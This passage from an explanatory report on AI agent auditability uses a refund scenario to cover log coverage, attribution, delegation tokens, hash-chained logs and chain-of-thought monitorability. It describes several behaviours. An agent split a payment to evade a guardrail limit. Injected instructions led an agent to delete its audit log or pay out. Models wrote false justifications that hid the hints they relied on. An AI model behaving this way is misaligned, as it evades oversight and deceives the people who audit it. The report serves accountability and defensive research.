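| LangSmith | 71.4% | Resulting state |
| Anthropic tool use | 71.4% | Policy |
| OpenTelemetry, for Google's Vertex Agent Engine | 42.9% | Policy, authorisation, resulting state |
| Model Context Protocol | 42.9% | Policy and operator's identity; inputs and resulting state only partial |

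All six examples showed the action but not the model's reasoning. An examiner with a trace like the OpenTelemetry example could see that agent B called the payment tool, but not which limit applied or whether anyone had authorised the payment.

The scores are weak evidence about the formats themselves. Solozobov used one handmade example per format, taken from a set included with his own software to show that it could read them, and he alone classified the results. An engineer could also add an authorisation field to an OpenTelemetry trace in an afternoon. The comparison is better evidence that a company can't assume its format will preserve what an audit needs. Solozobov plans a larger study with 20 to 50 real traces per format.

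The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, publishes PROV, a general vocabulary for describing how things came about in terms of entities, activities and agents. In the refund case, the email is an entity, sending it is an activity, and the supervisor and the software are both agents. Relations such as "was derived from" connect them, so a PROV record can show that the email's text came from the payment lookup, which a bare list of calls can't. An extension called PROV-AGENT adapts PROV to AI agents in scientific workflows. Using PROV doesn't ensure that a record is complete, because a company can describe some actions correctly and still leave out others.

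Mishra and Sharad identify a gap that matters for the missing block. A company can add an identifier to its OpenTelemetry records to show which delegated task each action belongs to, but if an entry has no identifier, the examiner can't tell whether nobody delegated the action or the software failed to record the delegation. PROV has no standard way to mark missing coverage either. Mishra and Sharad's gateway writes "unbound/unknown" in such cases, which at least prevents a program from assuming that a blank means no delegation. The event format in *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) similarly records which guardrails evaluated each proposed action, whether they allowed, denied or escalated it, and which policy version applied, so Agent B's first attempt would appear as a denial.

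### The privacy cost

A complete log of a refund handled by an agent would expose information about staff as well as the customer. It would show which supervisor approved the payment and when. Over a few months, these entries would reveal how quickly each supervisor works and how often they refuse requests, so a manager could use a log meant for checking agents to assess staff. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) cites earlier research which found that record-keeping for accountability can change how people work, raise concerns about surveillance and provoke resistance.

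The people an agent records may also get little in return. Of the 63 public papers, manuals and similar documents about agents that Shi and DiFranzo examined, 37 clearly described traces, but only six showed where someone could stop an action and only one showed how someone could challenge it. They chose documents with plenty of technical detail and looked only at public ones, so undisclosed controls may exist. Customers could still reasonably object to a system that keeps a permanent record of them but gives them no way to dispute what it did.

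Nian and colleagues reply that cost and privacy are constraints on how evidence is designed, not reasons to do without it. One way to work within those constraints is to record fewer fields, and their proposition helps decide which to keep. A log has to keep every field that any rule requires, but those rules don't prevent it from dropping the rest. The four refund rules require the amount and outcome of each payment attempt, the amount approved, the two email addresses, and the order of events. They don't require the customer's purchase history or the text of the email.

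If a record leaves out too much, some rules again become impossible to check. Mishra and Sharad's gateway records only metadata. It reduces every action to a basic verb such as "read", "write", "share" or "invoke", with optional labels for the kind of data and its sensitivity. That is enough to check whether an agent sent confidential data outside the company, but not whether a payment exceeded a limit, because the amount isn't recorded. The format in *Agent Flight Recorder* omits less. It keeps the tool and its arguments but excludes the model's raw reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers may forbid customers to log it.

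A company can redact data and still let an examiner check it. For the rule about the email address, the company could replace each address with a code computed from the address and a secret key. The same address always produces the same code, so an examiner can confirm that two addresses match without reading either. Without the key, anyone could compute the codes of likely addresses and compare them. If the codes differ, the examiner can't tell a typing error from a message to a stranger unless someone with access to the original addresses looks them up.

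Access rules limit who can read the log without removing anything from it. Shi and DiFranzo recommend separate views for different readers, linked by a shared identifier for each action. An auditor might see policy versions and permissions, while the customer might see only the action that concerned him, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and how to request a correction. The company could also hide approval times from the supervisors' managers. Access rules don't protect anyone if an attacker copies the whole log.

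These replies work fairly well for rules that the company wrote in advance, but much less well for a complaint that nobody foresaw, like the one that began the email case. None of the four refund rules would have required the company to keep the text of the message.

Retention limits involve the same trade-off over time. If the company deletes its logs after 30 days and a customer complains on day 40, coverage for that run is zero. The company could instead keep refund amounts and approvals for as long as customers can dispute a refund, and delete personal data and message texts sooner, once any legal minimum period has passed. After that earlier deletion, an examiner could still check the amount paid against the amount approved, but could check the email address only if the company had kept the two codes.

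## Attribution of actions to agents and people

An examiner with a complete list of the refund agents' actions would still need to know who carried out each one and on whose instructions. Nian and colleagues represent this as a responsibility chain, which starts with whoever carried out the action and runs back to the person or organisation that started the work. When agent B pays the customer, the chain runs from agent B to agent A to the employee.

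### Two measures of attribution

Let ρ(*s*) be the true chain for action *s*, and let ρ̂(*s*) be the part that an examiner can recover from the record, counting from the executor and stopping at the first gap. *P* is again the set of policy-relevant actions. *Attribution Completeness* is the share of actions whose whole chain she can recover, and *Attribution Chain Depth* is the average length of the recovered part:

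AC = |{*s* ∈ *P* : |ρ̂(*s*)| = |ρ(*s*)|}| / |*P*|

ACD = (1 / |*P*|) × Σ |ρ̂(*s*)|, summed over every *s* in *P*

In the refund case, suppose for now that the software adds the letter A or B whenever it records the agents' shared account, and the company knows which employee started agent A.

| Actions | True chain | Recovered part | Length recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 10 (A's queries and email) | A, employee | A, employee | 2 of 2 |
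| 3 (hand-over) | A, employee | Nothing | 0 of 2 |
| 4, 6 (payment lookup, approval request) | B, A, employee | B | 1 of 3 |
| 5, 8, 9 (blocked attempt, two payments) | B, A, employee | Nothing | 0 of 3 |
| 7 (approval) | Supervisor | Nothing | 0 of 1 |

Only three of the ten actions have a full chain, so completeness is 0.3. The recovered depth averages 0.8, while the true depth averages 2.4. The software didn't record the hand-over, so nothing in the log connects B to A. The entries for the approval and the two payments also omit the caller. An examiner could guess that B made the payments, since payments are B's job. If the company could prove that A had no access to the payment tool, she could rely on that guess and the average recovered depth would rise to 1.0, but completeness would still be 0.3.

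Because depth is counted from the executor, an entry that names the employee but not the agent scores zero, even though the examiner may most want to talk to the employee. Depth also depends on how many agents share the work, so a company that gave the whole refund to one agent would have shorter chains and a lower depth, even with a perfect record. Nian and colleagues therefore use depth only for diagnosis and set a minimum only for completeness.

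Measuring completeness, like measuring coverage, requires information from outside the log, including where each chain actually ends. The refund log alone does not rule out that an employee started B directly.

### Credentials, identifiers and delegation tokens

The simplest improvement is to give each agent its own credentials. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension of a common login standard, recommends that agents identify themselves with a pair of cryptographic keys and discourages shared secrets such as passwords. The agent signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the public one. A valid signature proves that the caller had the agent's key, but not who asked the agent to make the call. If another agent's software can read the key, the signature doesn't prove which agent made the call.

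An agent may run hundreds of times a day with the same key, so the key alone doesn't identify which run took an action. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each *instance*, roughly one session with one user, similar to an aircraft's tail number. The ID can carry other information, such as the deployer's name or earlier incidents, and can link an instance to the one that created it. If agent A launched agent B to issue a refund, for example, that link would make it possible to trace the refund from B back to A.

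An attacker could alter an ID on its way to the recipient, forge one in another company's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and digital signatures protect against forgery. To prevent misuse of a genuine ID, the deployer has to bind it to each of the agent's outputs, though even then the ID proves only which instance acted.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes "identity binding", which links an agent to a person or company as a number plate links a car to a driver. A trusted party could keep the identity private unless someone takes legal action.

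Neither an ID nor a key shows that anyone gave the agent permission. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes showing this with three linked tokens, small signed files that software can check. In the refund case, the employee would log in with an identity provider, which issues a token confirming who she is. She would register agent A, which has its own token describing it. She would then sign a delegation token that refers to the other two, limits what A may do and sets an expiry date. Before acting on A's request, the payment provider could check the signatures, the limits and whether the employee had withdrawn her permission.

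A delegation token proves that someone with an employee's signing key authorised an agent to act within set limits, but not that the employee understood those limits or that the agent followed her instructions. Nian and colleagues point out that such tokens cover only the moment of authorisation.

The second agent, B, also needs authority. South and colleagues suggest that the second agent reply with a precise statement of how it interprets its permissions, which the first agent or the user approves and logs. OIDC-A requires services to check the whole chain of delegations and allows no agent more authority than the party that delegated to it. If the employee could refund at most 500 euros, she could not authorize A or B to pay 900, but B could still make two payments of 450 unless someone checked the total.

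The effect on the refund log is easy to calculate if the company records the caller and the tokens with each action. Each row below adds one change to those in the rows above it.

| State of the log | Completeness | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Separate credentials, with the caller in every existing entry | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Delegation tokens that link B to A and the employee | 0.8 | 1.9 |
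| Entries for the hand-over and the blocked payment | 1.0 | 2.4 |

Separate credentials alone barely raise completeness, because most of B's chain comes before B. Delegation tokens raise it much more, but they don't help attribute actions that weren't logged.

Companies could adopt separate credentials today with ordinary tools. Delegation is harder. Much of the web relies on OAuth 2.0 for it, the standard that lets a calendar service read a user's flight bookings from an airline. *AI Identity* (2026) explains that OAuth assumes that a person is present to consent and that there is only one step of delegation. But an agent may act hours later and call several services in a row. If a company uses OAuth unchanged, its agents end up replaying the user's own token or using broad, long-lived keys, and both practices hide who acted.

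*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) reports that agents often impersonate users, for example by operating a browser as if they were the user. It recommends "on-behalf-of" tokens, which identify both the user and the agent. The paper describes common practice but doesn't survey companies, so it doesn't establish what share of them already do better. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged identity and delegation schemes for agents too new to assess at scale. IDs for single agent instances are also useful only if the services that receive them recognise them.

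Delegation tokens can also reduce privacy. If every service checks tokens with the same identity provider, that provider can track the employee's agents across services. South and colleagues discuss credentials that reveal only the facts a service needs and don't depend on a single provider, though these take more work to deploy widely.

### When two agents share a credential

Without the letters A and B, every complete entry in the refund log contains the same account, so the examiner can't identify the executor of any action and both metrics fall to zero. These scores may seem harsh, because the company still knows which account acted and probably which employee was behind it.

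For some disputes, though, zero is about right. Suppose a customer's message contained hidden instructions, and A, which reads the messages, used the shared account to call the payment tool. The entry for that call would look exactly like one of B's. The company would need to know which agent made the payment to decide whether to change how A handles messages or how B checks payments.

Other details can help narrow down which agent made the payment. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) uses the term "partial identifiers" for attributes that several agents may share, which here might include the model version and the time of a call. Together they could leave only one candidate, for instance if A had already stopped when the payment went out. But two instances of the same agent working at the same moment might match on every attribute. Chan, Kolt and colleagues note that user accounts separate only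 the activities of different users, and that any attacker can copy a system's name into a request. The letters A and B are therefore good evidence only if the software adds them independently of the agents, because letters that the agents write themselves are only declared records.

A person and an agent can also share a credential. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with basic credentials that don't describe the agent's limits. The portal gives the agent access to everything the doctor could use, including a video that the agent can't process. The agent adds a standard warning that it didn't use all the information, but the doctor overlooks the warning. An investigator with only the portal's log might never learn that the agent, not the doctor, opened the video. An on-behalf-of token would make this clear because it names both the doctor and the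 agent.

### Authorship when only the text survives

Sometimes no log is available. An employee may paste the agents' work into a report, leaving later readers with only the text. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tries to make such text traceable through *implicit execution tracing*. A language model gives every possible next token a score before it picks one. The method shifts these scores slightly, in a pattern that depends on the preceding text and a secret key, which is different for each agent. The pattern is almost impossible to detect in a single word but becomes detectable over a longer passage. An auditor who holds all the keys moves a 64-token window along the text, calculates how well each agent's pattern fits, and looks for points where the best-fitting agent changes.

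The researchers tested groups of four, five and six agents arranged in a chain, a star or a tree, with 484 samples for each of the nine combinations. Their method assigned 81.8% to 86.7% of tokens to the right agent. They also adapted two existing watermarking methods by giving each agent its own key, and these reached 74.4% to 84.2%. In each combination, the new method beat the better of the two by 2.4 to 6.5 percentage points, so most of the benefit seems to come from giving each agent its own key. Two language models given only the text stayed below 33%, not much better than chance.

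In a separate experiment, another model read records of failed runs and had to name the agent responsible for each failure. With the agents' names in place, it was right in 33% to 54% of cases, depending on how it worked through the record. After the researchers removed the names, its accuracy was 21.5% to 24.5% with tracing and 0% to 4.2% without. This gap is unsurprising because, without tracing, the stripped record called every agent "Agent", so the model had almost no means of naming the right one. The comparison with the original records is more informative, and it shows that tracing preserved only 45% to 65% of the accuracy that the model achieved with the names.

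Nian, Cao and colleagues assume that the agents are honest and apply their keys, and don't test deliberate forgery or removal. Translating the text into Chinese and back lowered token accuracy by more than five percentage points, as did replacing a tenth of its segments with unmarked text. They were also testing their own tool. *Auditable Agents*, which has the same first author and relies on these results, acknowledges that independent replication would strengthen its case.

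In the refund case, tracing might help establish which agent wrote a disputed paragraph of the email. It would help little with the payments, because an instruction to pay 450 euros is probably much shorter than the 64-token window. It also would not reveal who asked the agent to write the paragraph. The company would also need control over how the model chooses its tokens, which it may not have if it rents the model from another firm.

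### Several contributors to one outcome

Suppose the company owed the customer only 450 euros, but A passed on the figure of 900 without checking it. The guardrail limited single payments but not totals, the supervisor approved the request without reading it, and B split the sum in two. The chain for the second payment is still B, A, employee. It omits the supervisor and whoever configured the guardrail, but includes an employee who may only have forwarded the customer's message. The examiner could therefore lack much of the explanation even if completeness is 1.

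Nian and colleagues suggest replacing the chain with a graph in such cases. An arrow connects two agents, tools or people if the output of one influenced the action of the other, and the examiner has to recover the relevant part of the graph. They don't work out a formula for this version or measure it on a real system.

It is also hard to decide where the arrows belong. Wang and colleagues separate what influenced an outcome from what supports it, since a false note in an agent's memory can cause an action without justifying it. The log might show that B received A's figure, but the examiner would have to replay the run with the correct figure to find out whether the error mattered. If she did this for each contribution and found that a correct figure, a refusal by the supervisor or a limit on totals would each have prevented the overpayment, she would have no way to rank the three causes.

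Changing only one contribution per replay can also make every contributor appear blameless. If A and a third agent had both given B the wrong figure, correcting one might leave B to act on the other. The examiner would have to change contributions in combination. With ten contributors there are 1,024 combinations, and she would need to replay each several times because models don't always respond the same way.

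Some contributors may be outside the run. Nian and colleagues cite research in which agents served several users from a shared store of information, and material from one user affected another without any attack. If that happened with this refund, no chain for it would lead to the other customer. If the agents belong to different companies, each may hold only its own part of the trace.

### Causal, authorising and legal responsibility

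Replays provide evidence about *causal responsibility*, meaning which contributions made a difference. A badly configured guardrail or a web page can be causally responsible. *Authorising responsibility* lies with whoever gave permission, such as the employee who delegated the task or the supervisor who approved the payment. Delegation tokens and approval records are evidence of it. *Legal responsibility* lies with whoever must answer for the outcome in law. That can't be the agent, because AI agents are not legal entities, as Chan, Wei and colleagues note. They suggest that the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the company could each bear some of the responsibility.

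Suppose A's email had promised the customer another 900 euros. A caused the promise and nobody authorised it, but the company might still have to keep it. South and colleagues describe a similar dispute in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its website's chatbot. The judge ruled that the airline was liable even though the chatbot had produced the answer by itself, because the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure.

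Under the legal doctrine of *apparent authority*, an agent's act can bind a company if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had permission, even if the company never gave it. The doctrine developed for human agents, and South and colleagues say it is still uncertain how courts will apply it to AI. They hope that signed delegation will reduce the need to rely on appearances. It might between businesses, because a payment provider that had checked a 500-euro limit could hardly claim it believed the agent could spend 900. But a customer who only reads the email never sees the token, so he would still have to judge by appearances.

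## Integrity of the record and the combined test of auditability

Suppose the company repairs the refund log so that every action has a complete entry, including the sums, and an examiner can trace each one to the employee. One entry shows that the supervisor approved a single payment of 450 euros, and the next two show that agent B paid 450 euros twice. Before the examiner arrives, an administrator changes the approved sum to 900. The log still gets perfect scores for coverage, fidelity and attribution, and the examiner concludes that B stayed within the approved sum.

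An agent can damage a log too. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to summarise customer feedback. Hidden instructions in the feedback lead it to send the database a command that deletes the audit log.

### Four levels of protection

Nian and colleagues call the protection of a record its *Integrity Strength* and rank it on four levels:

- *Level 0, none:* people with access to the log can change it without detection.
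- *Level 1, append-only:* the storage accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone delete or reorder old ones.
- *Level 2, hash-chained:* each entry has a code that depends on all earlier entries, so changing one entry breaks the links after it.
- *Level 3, signed:* entries or batches of entries carry digital signatures, which an outsider can check without relying on the company's system.

The codes at level 2 come from a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short code. The same text always gives the same code, and changing a single digit gives a completely different one. To build a chain, the software calculates each code from the entry's text and the previous code:

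*h*₁ = H("start", entry 1), *h*₂ = H(*h*₁, entry 2), *h*₃ = H(*h*₂, entry 3)

The codes below are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Original text | Stored code | Code recalculated with 900 euros in entry 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Supervisor approves 450 euros | 7c1e | b204 |
| 2 | B pays 450 euros | 93af | 5d68 |
| 3 | B pays 450 euros | e05b | 1fa7 |

The examiner recalculates the codes from the log she receives. Entry 1 gives b204, but the stored code is 7c1e, so she knows someone changed the entry or its code. If the administrator had also replaced 7c1e with b204, the mismatch would move to entry 2, because its stored code depends on 7c1e. To remove every mismatch, he has to recalculate the chain to the end, which changes the last code from e05b to 1fa7.

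Recalculating the chain is quick and requires no secret, so the hash chain protects the log from him only if someone outside his control has kept the code e05b. Signatures make tampering harder, because he needs the private key to sign a new chain. But if the company holds that key, it can easily sign a false chain itself.

The four levels don't reflect who controls the protection. An append-only store run by another firm is only level 1, but in a dispute with the company it may be better evidence than a level 3 log whose signing key is on the company's own server.

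### What an intact chain doesn't prove

A chain can be intact even if the log is incomplete or false. If the software never wrote an entry for the blocked payment, the entries before and after it still link to each other. If the payment tool returned "ok" for a transfer that failed, the chain preserves the false result.

Signatures also protect a log only from the moment of signing, as Nian and colleagues point out. If the company keeps its log in an ordinary database and signs it every night, an administrator can change the day's entries before they are signed. If the company first signs the log after a customer complains, the signature is very weak evidence in that dispute.

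Entries at the end of a chain are especially easy to remove. If the administrator deletes entry 3, the second payment disappears from the record, but the first two entries still form a valid chain. To detect the deletion, an auditor has to know from another source what the last code was or how many entries there should be. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026) write in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* that an auditor can replay a chain to confirm that nobody has altered or truncated the log, which is too optimistic about truncation, at least for a simple chain.

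### What an outside witness adds

An outside witness can supply that information. The company regularly sends its latest code to another organisation, which stores it with the time of receipt. The code by itself reveals almost nothing about the customer. If the witness received e05b at 15:00, the administrator can't later present a chain that ends in 1fa7, or one without entry 3, as the 15:00 record.

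The idea is older than language models. *Security of mobile agents* describes Giovanni Vigna's method for checking programs that travel from one computer to another. Each computer logs what the program did there, then submits a hash of the log. A trusted third party can keep the hashes. If a result looks suspicious, the program's owner can request the logs and check them.

Ojewale and colleagues suggest using an external timestamping service, or a ledger that a neutral party runs for several organisations. The ledger would help if agents A and B belonged to different companies. Each company could publish a signed reference to its log with a few harmless fields, and an examiner could confirm that the two logs match without either company disclosing its full log.

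A timestamp proves that an entry existed by a certain time, but not that the payment it describes took place. The company can also alter anything it has written since it last sent a code, which could be up to an hour of entries if it sends codes hourly. It could also keep two chains, send codes from both, and later produce the more flattering one, unless the witness accepts only one chain for each system.

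Chains make it harder to delete personal data. If the company erases the text of the customer's email from an entry, that entry no longer matches its code. One solution is to put only a hash of the email in the chain, as Ojewale and colleagues' software does for model requests and responses. The company can then delete the email without breaking the chain, and a customer who still has the exact text can show that it matches the hash.

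### What protection costs and how common it is

Aegis, the layer that intercepts an agent's tool calls, gives each agent its own signing key and links the signed records in a hash chain. In a test on a local installation, its median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, with 95% of calls delayed by at most 14.7 milliseconds and 99% by at most 23.1. A graph in the same paper gives slightly different figures. Calls that need human approval take much longer, because the agent waits up to five minutes for a decision.

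Yuan and colleagues say the timing includes extracting the text of the call, the round trip to the gateway, classifying the call and checking it against the rules, but they don't list signing or chaining. The test is good evidence that interception is fast, but it doesn't clearly show how much overhead a protected record adds, although Nian and colleagues cite it for both.

*Governed MCP* (2026), which describes a similar layer inside an operating system, times the log separately. Adding an entry to its hash chain took 0.73 microseconds, about 11,000 times less than the median delay of Aegis. The two systems differ in many ways, and signing would add to this figure, but chaining is very unlikely to cause a noticeable delay. A company will probably spend more on guarding the keys and arranging a witness than on the calculations.

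Yuan and colleagues designed Aegis on the assumption that the model may misbehave but the software around it can be trusted. This makes it a sensible defence against an agent that tries to delete its own log, but much less of one against a company that wants to rewrite the log.

The system by Ojewale and colleagues mainly records the history of a model. Small programs log events such as training, evaluation, deployment and changes to settings, while staff enter approvals and exceptions by hand. The software links these records in one chain that auditors can search and verify. In the refund case, the log could show which model version and instructions were in use that day and who had approved them, but the company would have to add its own records of the agents' tool calls. The software is a proof of concept. Ojewale and colleagues describe its overhead as modest but report no measurements.

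Few other systems seem to offer this kind of protection. Wang and colleagues found little reporting of tamper-evident traces in the 71 works they reviewed, and Nian and colleagues found only two approaches with any such protection in their comparison. Both reviews mostly cover research, and 26 of the 71 works are benchmarks or datasets, whose creators have little reason to guard against tampering. Companies may also protect their logs without publishing the details. The reviews are therefore better evidence of neglect of integrity by researchers than by companies.

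### The combined test

Nian and colleagues combine seven of their metrics into one test. A run is auditable, with respect to a given set of rules, if

ACR ≥ τ₁, RF ≥ τ₂, LPC ≥ τ₃, GB ≤ τ₄, SPDR ≥ τ₅, AC ≥ τ₆ and IS ≥ τ₇,

where each τ is a threshold for that particular deployment and IS is the integrity level. They leave out the average length of the recovered chains, the delay before a violation becomes detectable and the time needed to verify the record. Those three describe how good or convenient an audit would be, and a run can pass the test with poor values for all of them.

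The run has to meet every threshold because strength in one property can't make up for weakness in another. Suppose a log scores 1 for coverage, fidelity, phase coverage, decidability and attribution, but has no protection against changes. If the integrity levels were converted to a scale from 0 to 1, the six scores would still average 0.83. But the company could have rewritten any entry, so an examiner who doubts the company can't rely on the other five scores. Similarly, if a well-protected log lacks the amounts paid, she can't use it to decide whether a payment exceeded its limit.

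The result depends heavily on the thresholds. The table shows the results of applying two invented sets of thresholds to the refund log as it was before the repairs, assuming the company kept the log in an ordinary database.

| Metric | Refund log | Lenient threshold | Strict threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 0.8 | At least 0.75 | 1 |
| Fidelity | 0.775 | At least 0.75 | At least 0.95 |
| Phase coverage | 0.71 | At least 0.7 | 1 |
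| Gap Burden | 2 steps | At most 3 steps | 0 steps |
| Decidability | 0.5 | At least 0.5 | 1 |
| Attribution completeness | 0.3 | At least 0.25 | At least 0.9 |
| Integrity | Level 0 | Level 0 | Level 3 |

The log meets all the lenient thresholds but none of the strict ones, so a company that sets its own thresholds could declare almost any log auditable.

No one has shown how to set the thresholds properly. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that they offer no empirical guidance, and suggest consulting experts, working from regulations or running benchmarks. They also haven't audited a deployed system through to a verdict. Even a threshold that sounds strict may be too low for some actions. With coverage of 0.99, a company that makes a million payments could have no record of 10,000 of them. Separate thresholds for payments and routine lookups would make more sense than one figure for both.

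### The Auditability Card and composite scores

A company could report on its system before anyone agrees on thresholds. Nian and colleagues propose an *Auditability Card* with six questions and fill in a partial example for Aegis.

| Question | Example answer for Aegis |
|---|---|
| Which policy-relevant actions does the system record? | Tool calls, with name, arguments, output, time and policy decision |
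| Which phases does the record cover? | Allowed, blocked, pending and approved calls, but not chains of delegation |
| Which rules can a program check? | Configurable structural rules; the decision is stored with each call |
| What responsibility chain is available? | The immediate executor and session; only part of the chain before that |
| What protects the record from changes? | Level 3: signatures and a hash chain |
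| What happens if logs are missing or detached? | No built-in recovery; an examiner needs outside evidence |

The proposal is that papers and benchmarks include the card and that agent frameworks generate part of it automatically. The card is short enough to make this realistic, and its questions about delegation and missing logs reveal real weaknesses in Aegis. But the system's own builders supply the answers, and some are less informative than they look. A reader can't tell from "Tool calls" whether any calls bypass the software, or from "Level 3" who holds the signing keys, so a buyer would need to ask about both.

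The card describes a system, so it wouldn't settle a dispute over a particular refund. In *Transparency in Agentic AI*, Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026) propose a "Minimal Explanation Packet" for single outcomes. It contains a summary of the agent's plan, the inputs and outputs of its tools, hashes of the evidence, and information about policies and fairness. They haven't tested it on a deployed system.

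*AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) goes further and combines many properties into one number. Its framework uses an agent's trace to give ten scores from 0 to 100, covering properties such as planning, choice of tools and resistance to attacks. It assesses behaviour and needs full access to the trace, so it can't replace a test of the record. Its "execution integrity" score measures departures from the expected steps, not tampering.

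The *Composite Trust Score* is a weighted average of the ten scores. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent with 0 for security and 100 for everything else would average 92. To avoid this, Nag and colleagues cap the total at 30 if the score for security, execution integrity or faithfulness to the tools' results is 29.9 or lower. A failure in one of the other seven can still have little effect on the total. For example, a score near 0 for "instruction integrity" means that a malicious instruction succeeded, but the total could still be about 85 if the other scores were perfect.

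Nag and colleagues ran five models once on each of nine tasks. In a task with hidden instructions in an email, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 91, although the framework classified that run as "unsafe compliance", its label for an agent that understands a malicious instruction and carries it out. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged all 45 runs, and it came first overall. The composite score's weights are defaults that still need calibration. The results are too limited to rank the models, but they show that a composite score can be high when a more specific label indicates a serious problem. Publishing all seven values from the test by Nian and colleagues would be more useful than publishing a composite score or only a pass.

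### How a company could inflate its scores

Suppose agent A also made 90 harmless reads, such as looking up opening hours, during the preparation phase of the refund run. The log has a complete entry for each one. The company originally left these reads off its list of relevant actions, and now it adds them.

| Metric | 10 relevant actions | 100 relevant actions |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | 8/10 = 0.8 | 98/100 = 0.98 |
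| Fidelity | 0.775 | 0.98 |
| Attribution completeness | 3/10 = 0.3 | 93/100 = 0.93 |
| Phase coverage | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Gap Burden | 2 steps | 2 steps |
| Decidability | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The log itself hasn't changed. It still omits the hand-over and the blocked payment, and it still lacks the sums.

The combined test offers some protection, because the extra reads don't affect the last three metrics. But the company could inflate decidability by adding 16 trivial rules that an examiner can decide from the log, which would raise it from 2/4 to 18/20. It could also label everything from the blocked attempt to the second payment as a single "payment" phase. The missing block would then fall inside a phase that the examiner can observe, so Gap Burden would drop to one step and phase coverage would rise to 0.8.

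Some of these choices could be honest. A company might reasonably include reads of customer data, for example, because they are relevant to privacy rules. Separate results for each type of action would keep those reads from hiding other gaps. The refund log would still cover only two of three payment attempts and none of the hand-overs, however many reads the company added.

Nian and colleagues leave the list of relevant actions to each deployment. In practice, the operator might choose the list, and it has the most to gain from a favourable one. The operator knows its tools best and could write the first draft, but an independent examiner or a regulator should settle the list, phases, rules and thresholds before the runs they apply to, and revise the list when the agent gets new tools. The outside witness could keep a dated hash of each version so that the operator couldn't change the list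 after a complaint.

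## Stated reasoning as evidence of why an agent acted

Suppose the refund log is now complete and unaltered. It shows that a guardrail blocked agent B's payment of 900 euros and that B then paid 450 euros twice. The examiner still wants to know why B split the sum. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which researchers call the *chain of thought*. Suppose B wrote, "The customer would prefer two instalments." If that was the reason, B was being helpful. But B may have split the sum to get under the limit on single payments, which would be a much bigger problem for the company.

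### Faithfulness and monitorability

Reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects what caused the action. It is *monitorable* if a reader can use it to predict a property of the agent's behaviour, such as whether the agent broke a rule. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of reasoning that is monitorable but not completely faithful. A model doing long multiplication may use the fact that 2 × 2 = 4 without writing it down. The text omits part of the calculation, but a reader who knows the fact can follow it.

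Conversely, if B wrote its true reason in a shorthand that nobody else understood, the text would be faithful but useless to a reader. Guan and colleagues call this a failure of legibility.

They work for OpenAI and care about faithfulness only as far as it affects monitorability, because complete faithfulness is too strict a requirement and may be impossible to measure. That makes sense for catching bad behaviour in general, but an examiner with a single disputed payment needs more, because she could correctly predict from the sentence about instalments that B would pay twice and still be wrong about why.

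### Testing faithfulness

Researchers test faithfulness by changing an input that alters the action and checking whether the reasoning mentions it. The examiner could replay the refund several times without the limit on single payments. If B then usually paid 900 euros at once, the limit had influenced its decision to split the payment, and B's stated reason had left the limit out.

Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a test Anthropic ran in April 2025, in which researchers gave two models hints about the answers to test questions. When the models used the hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned them 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. In another experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that followed the hints. The models often wrote false justifications for those answers and didn't mention the hints.

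Both models are old, and the test is strict. Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava objected in July 2026 that a hint can shape the written steps without being named in them. For some models, other measures of faithfulness accepted more than half of the explanations that the hint test had rejected. The 25% is therefore not the share of Claude's reasoning that was faithful. But the strict test is close to what an examiner needs, because she would not learn about the limit from B's reasoning if the limit influenced that reasoning without appearing in it.

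A fair test should also require the text to reveal only the key factors behind an answer, since no text can reflect every detail of a model's computation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) uses this standard.

### Scoring monitorability

In a monitorability test, a second model, the monitor, reads the reasoning and answers a question about what the agent did. Researchers then compare its answers with the truth. OpenAI's measure, which Guan and colleagues introduced in late 2025, is called g-mean². *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the formula:

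g-mean² = TPR × TNR

The monitor's true positive rate (TPR) is how often it flags runs that have the property. Its true negative rate (TNR) is how often it leaves runs without the property unflagged.

In an invented example, an agent completes 200 refund runs and breaks a rule in 40 of them. The monitor flags 30 of those 40, so its true positive rate (TPR) is 0.75. It also flags 16 of the 160 harmless runs, so its true negative rate (TNR) is 144/160 = 0.9. The product of the two rates, g-mean², is 0.675. A monitor that never flagged anything would be right in 80% of the runs but would score 0. Flagging runs by coin toss would score about 0.25.

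Tests that plant an influence need a correction, because the agent might have acted the same way without it. Suppose researchers add the note "valued customer" to a file and run the task 30 times with the note and 30 times without it. The agent grants the refund in 24 runs with the note and in 6 without it. The rates are *p*₁ = 0.8 and *p*₀ = 0.2, and the total effect is their difference, 0.6. The smallest share of the 24 refunds that the note can have caused is

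*R* = (*p*₁ − *p*₀) / *p*₁ = 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75,

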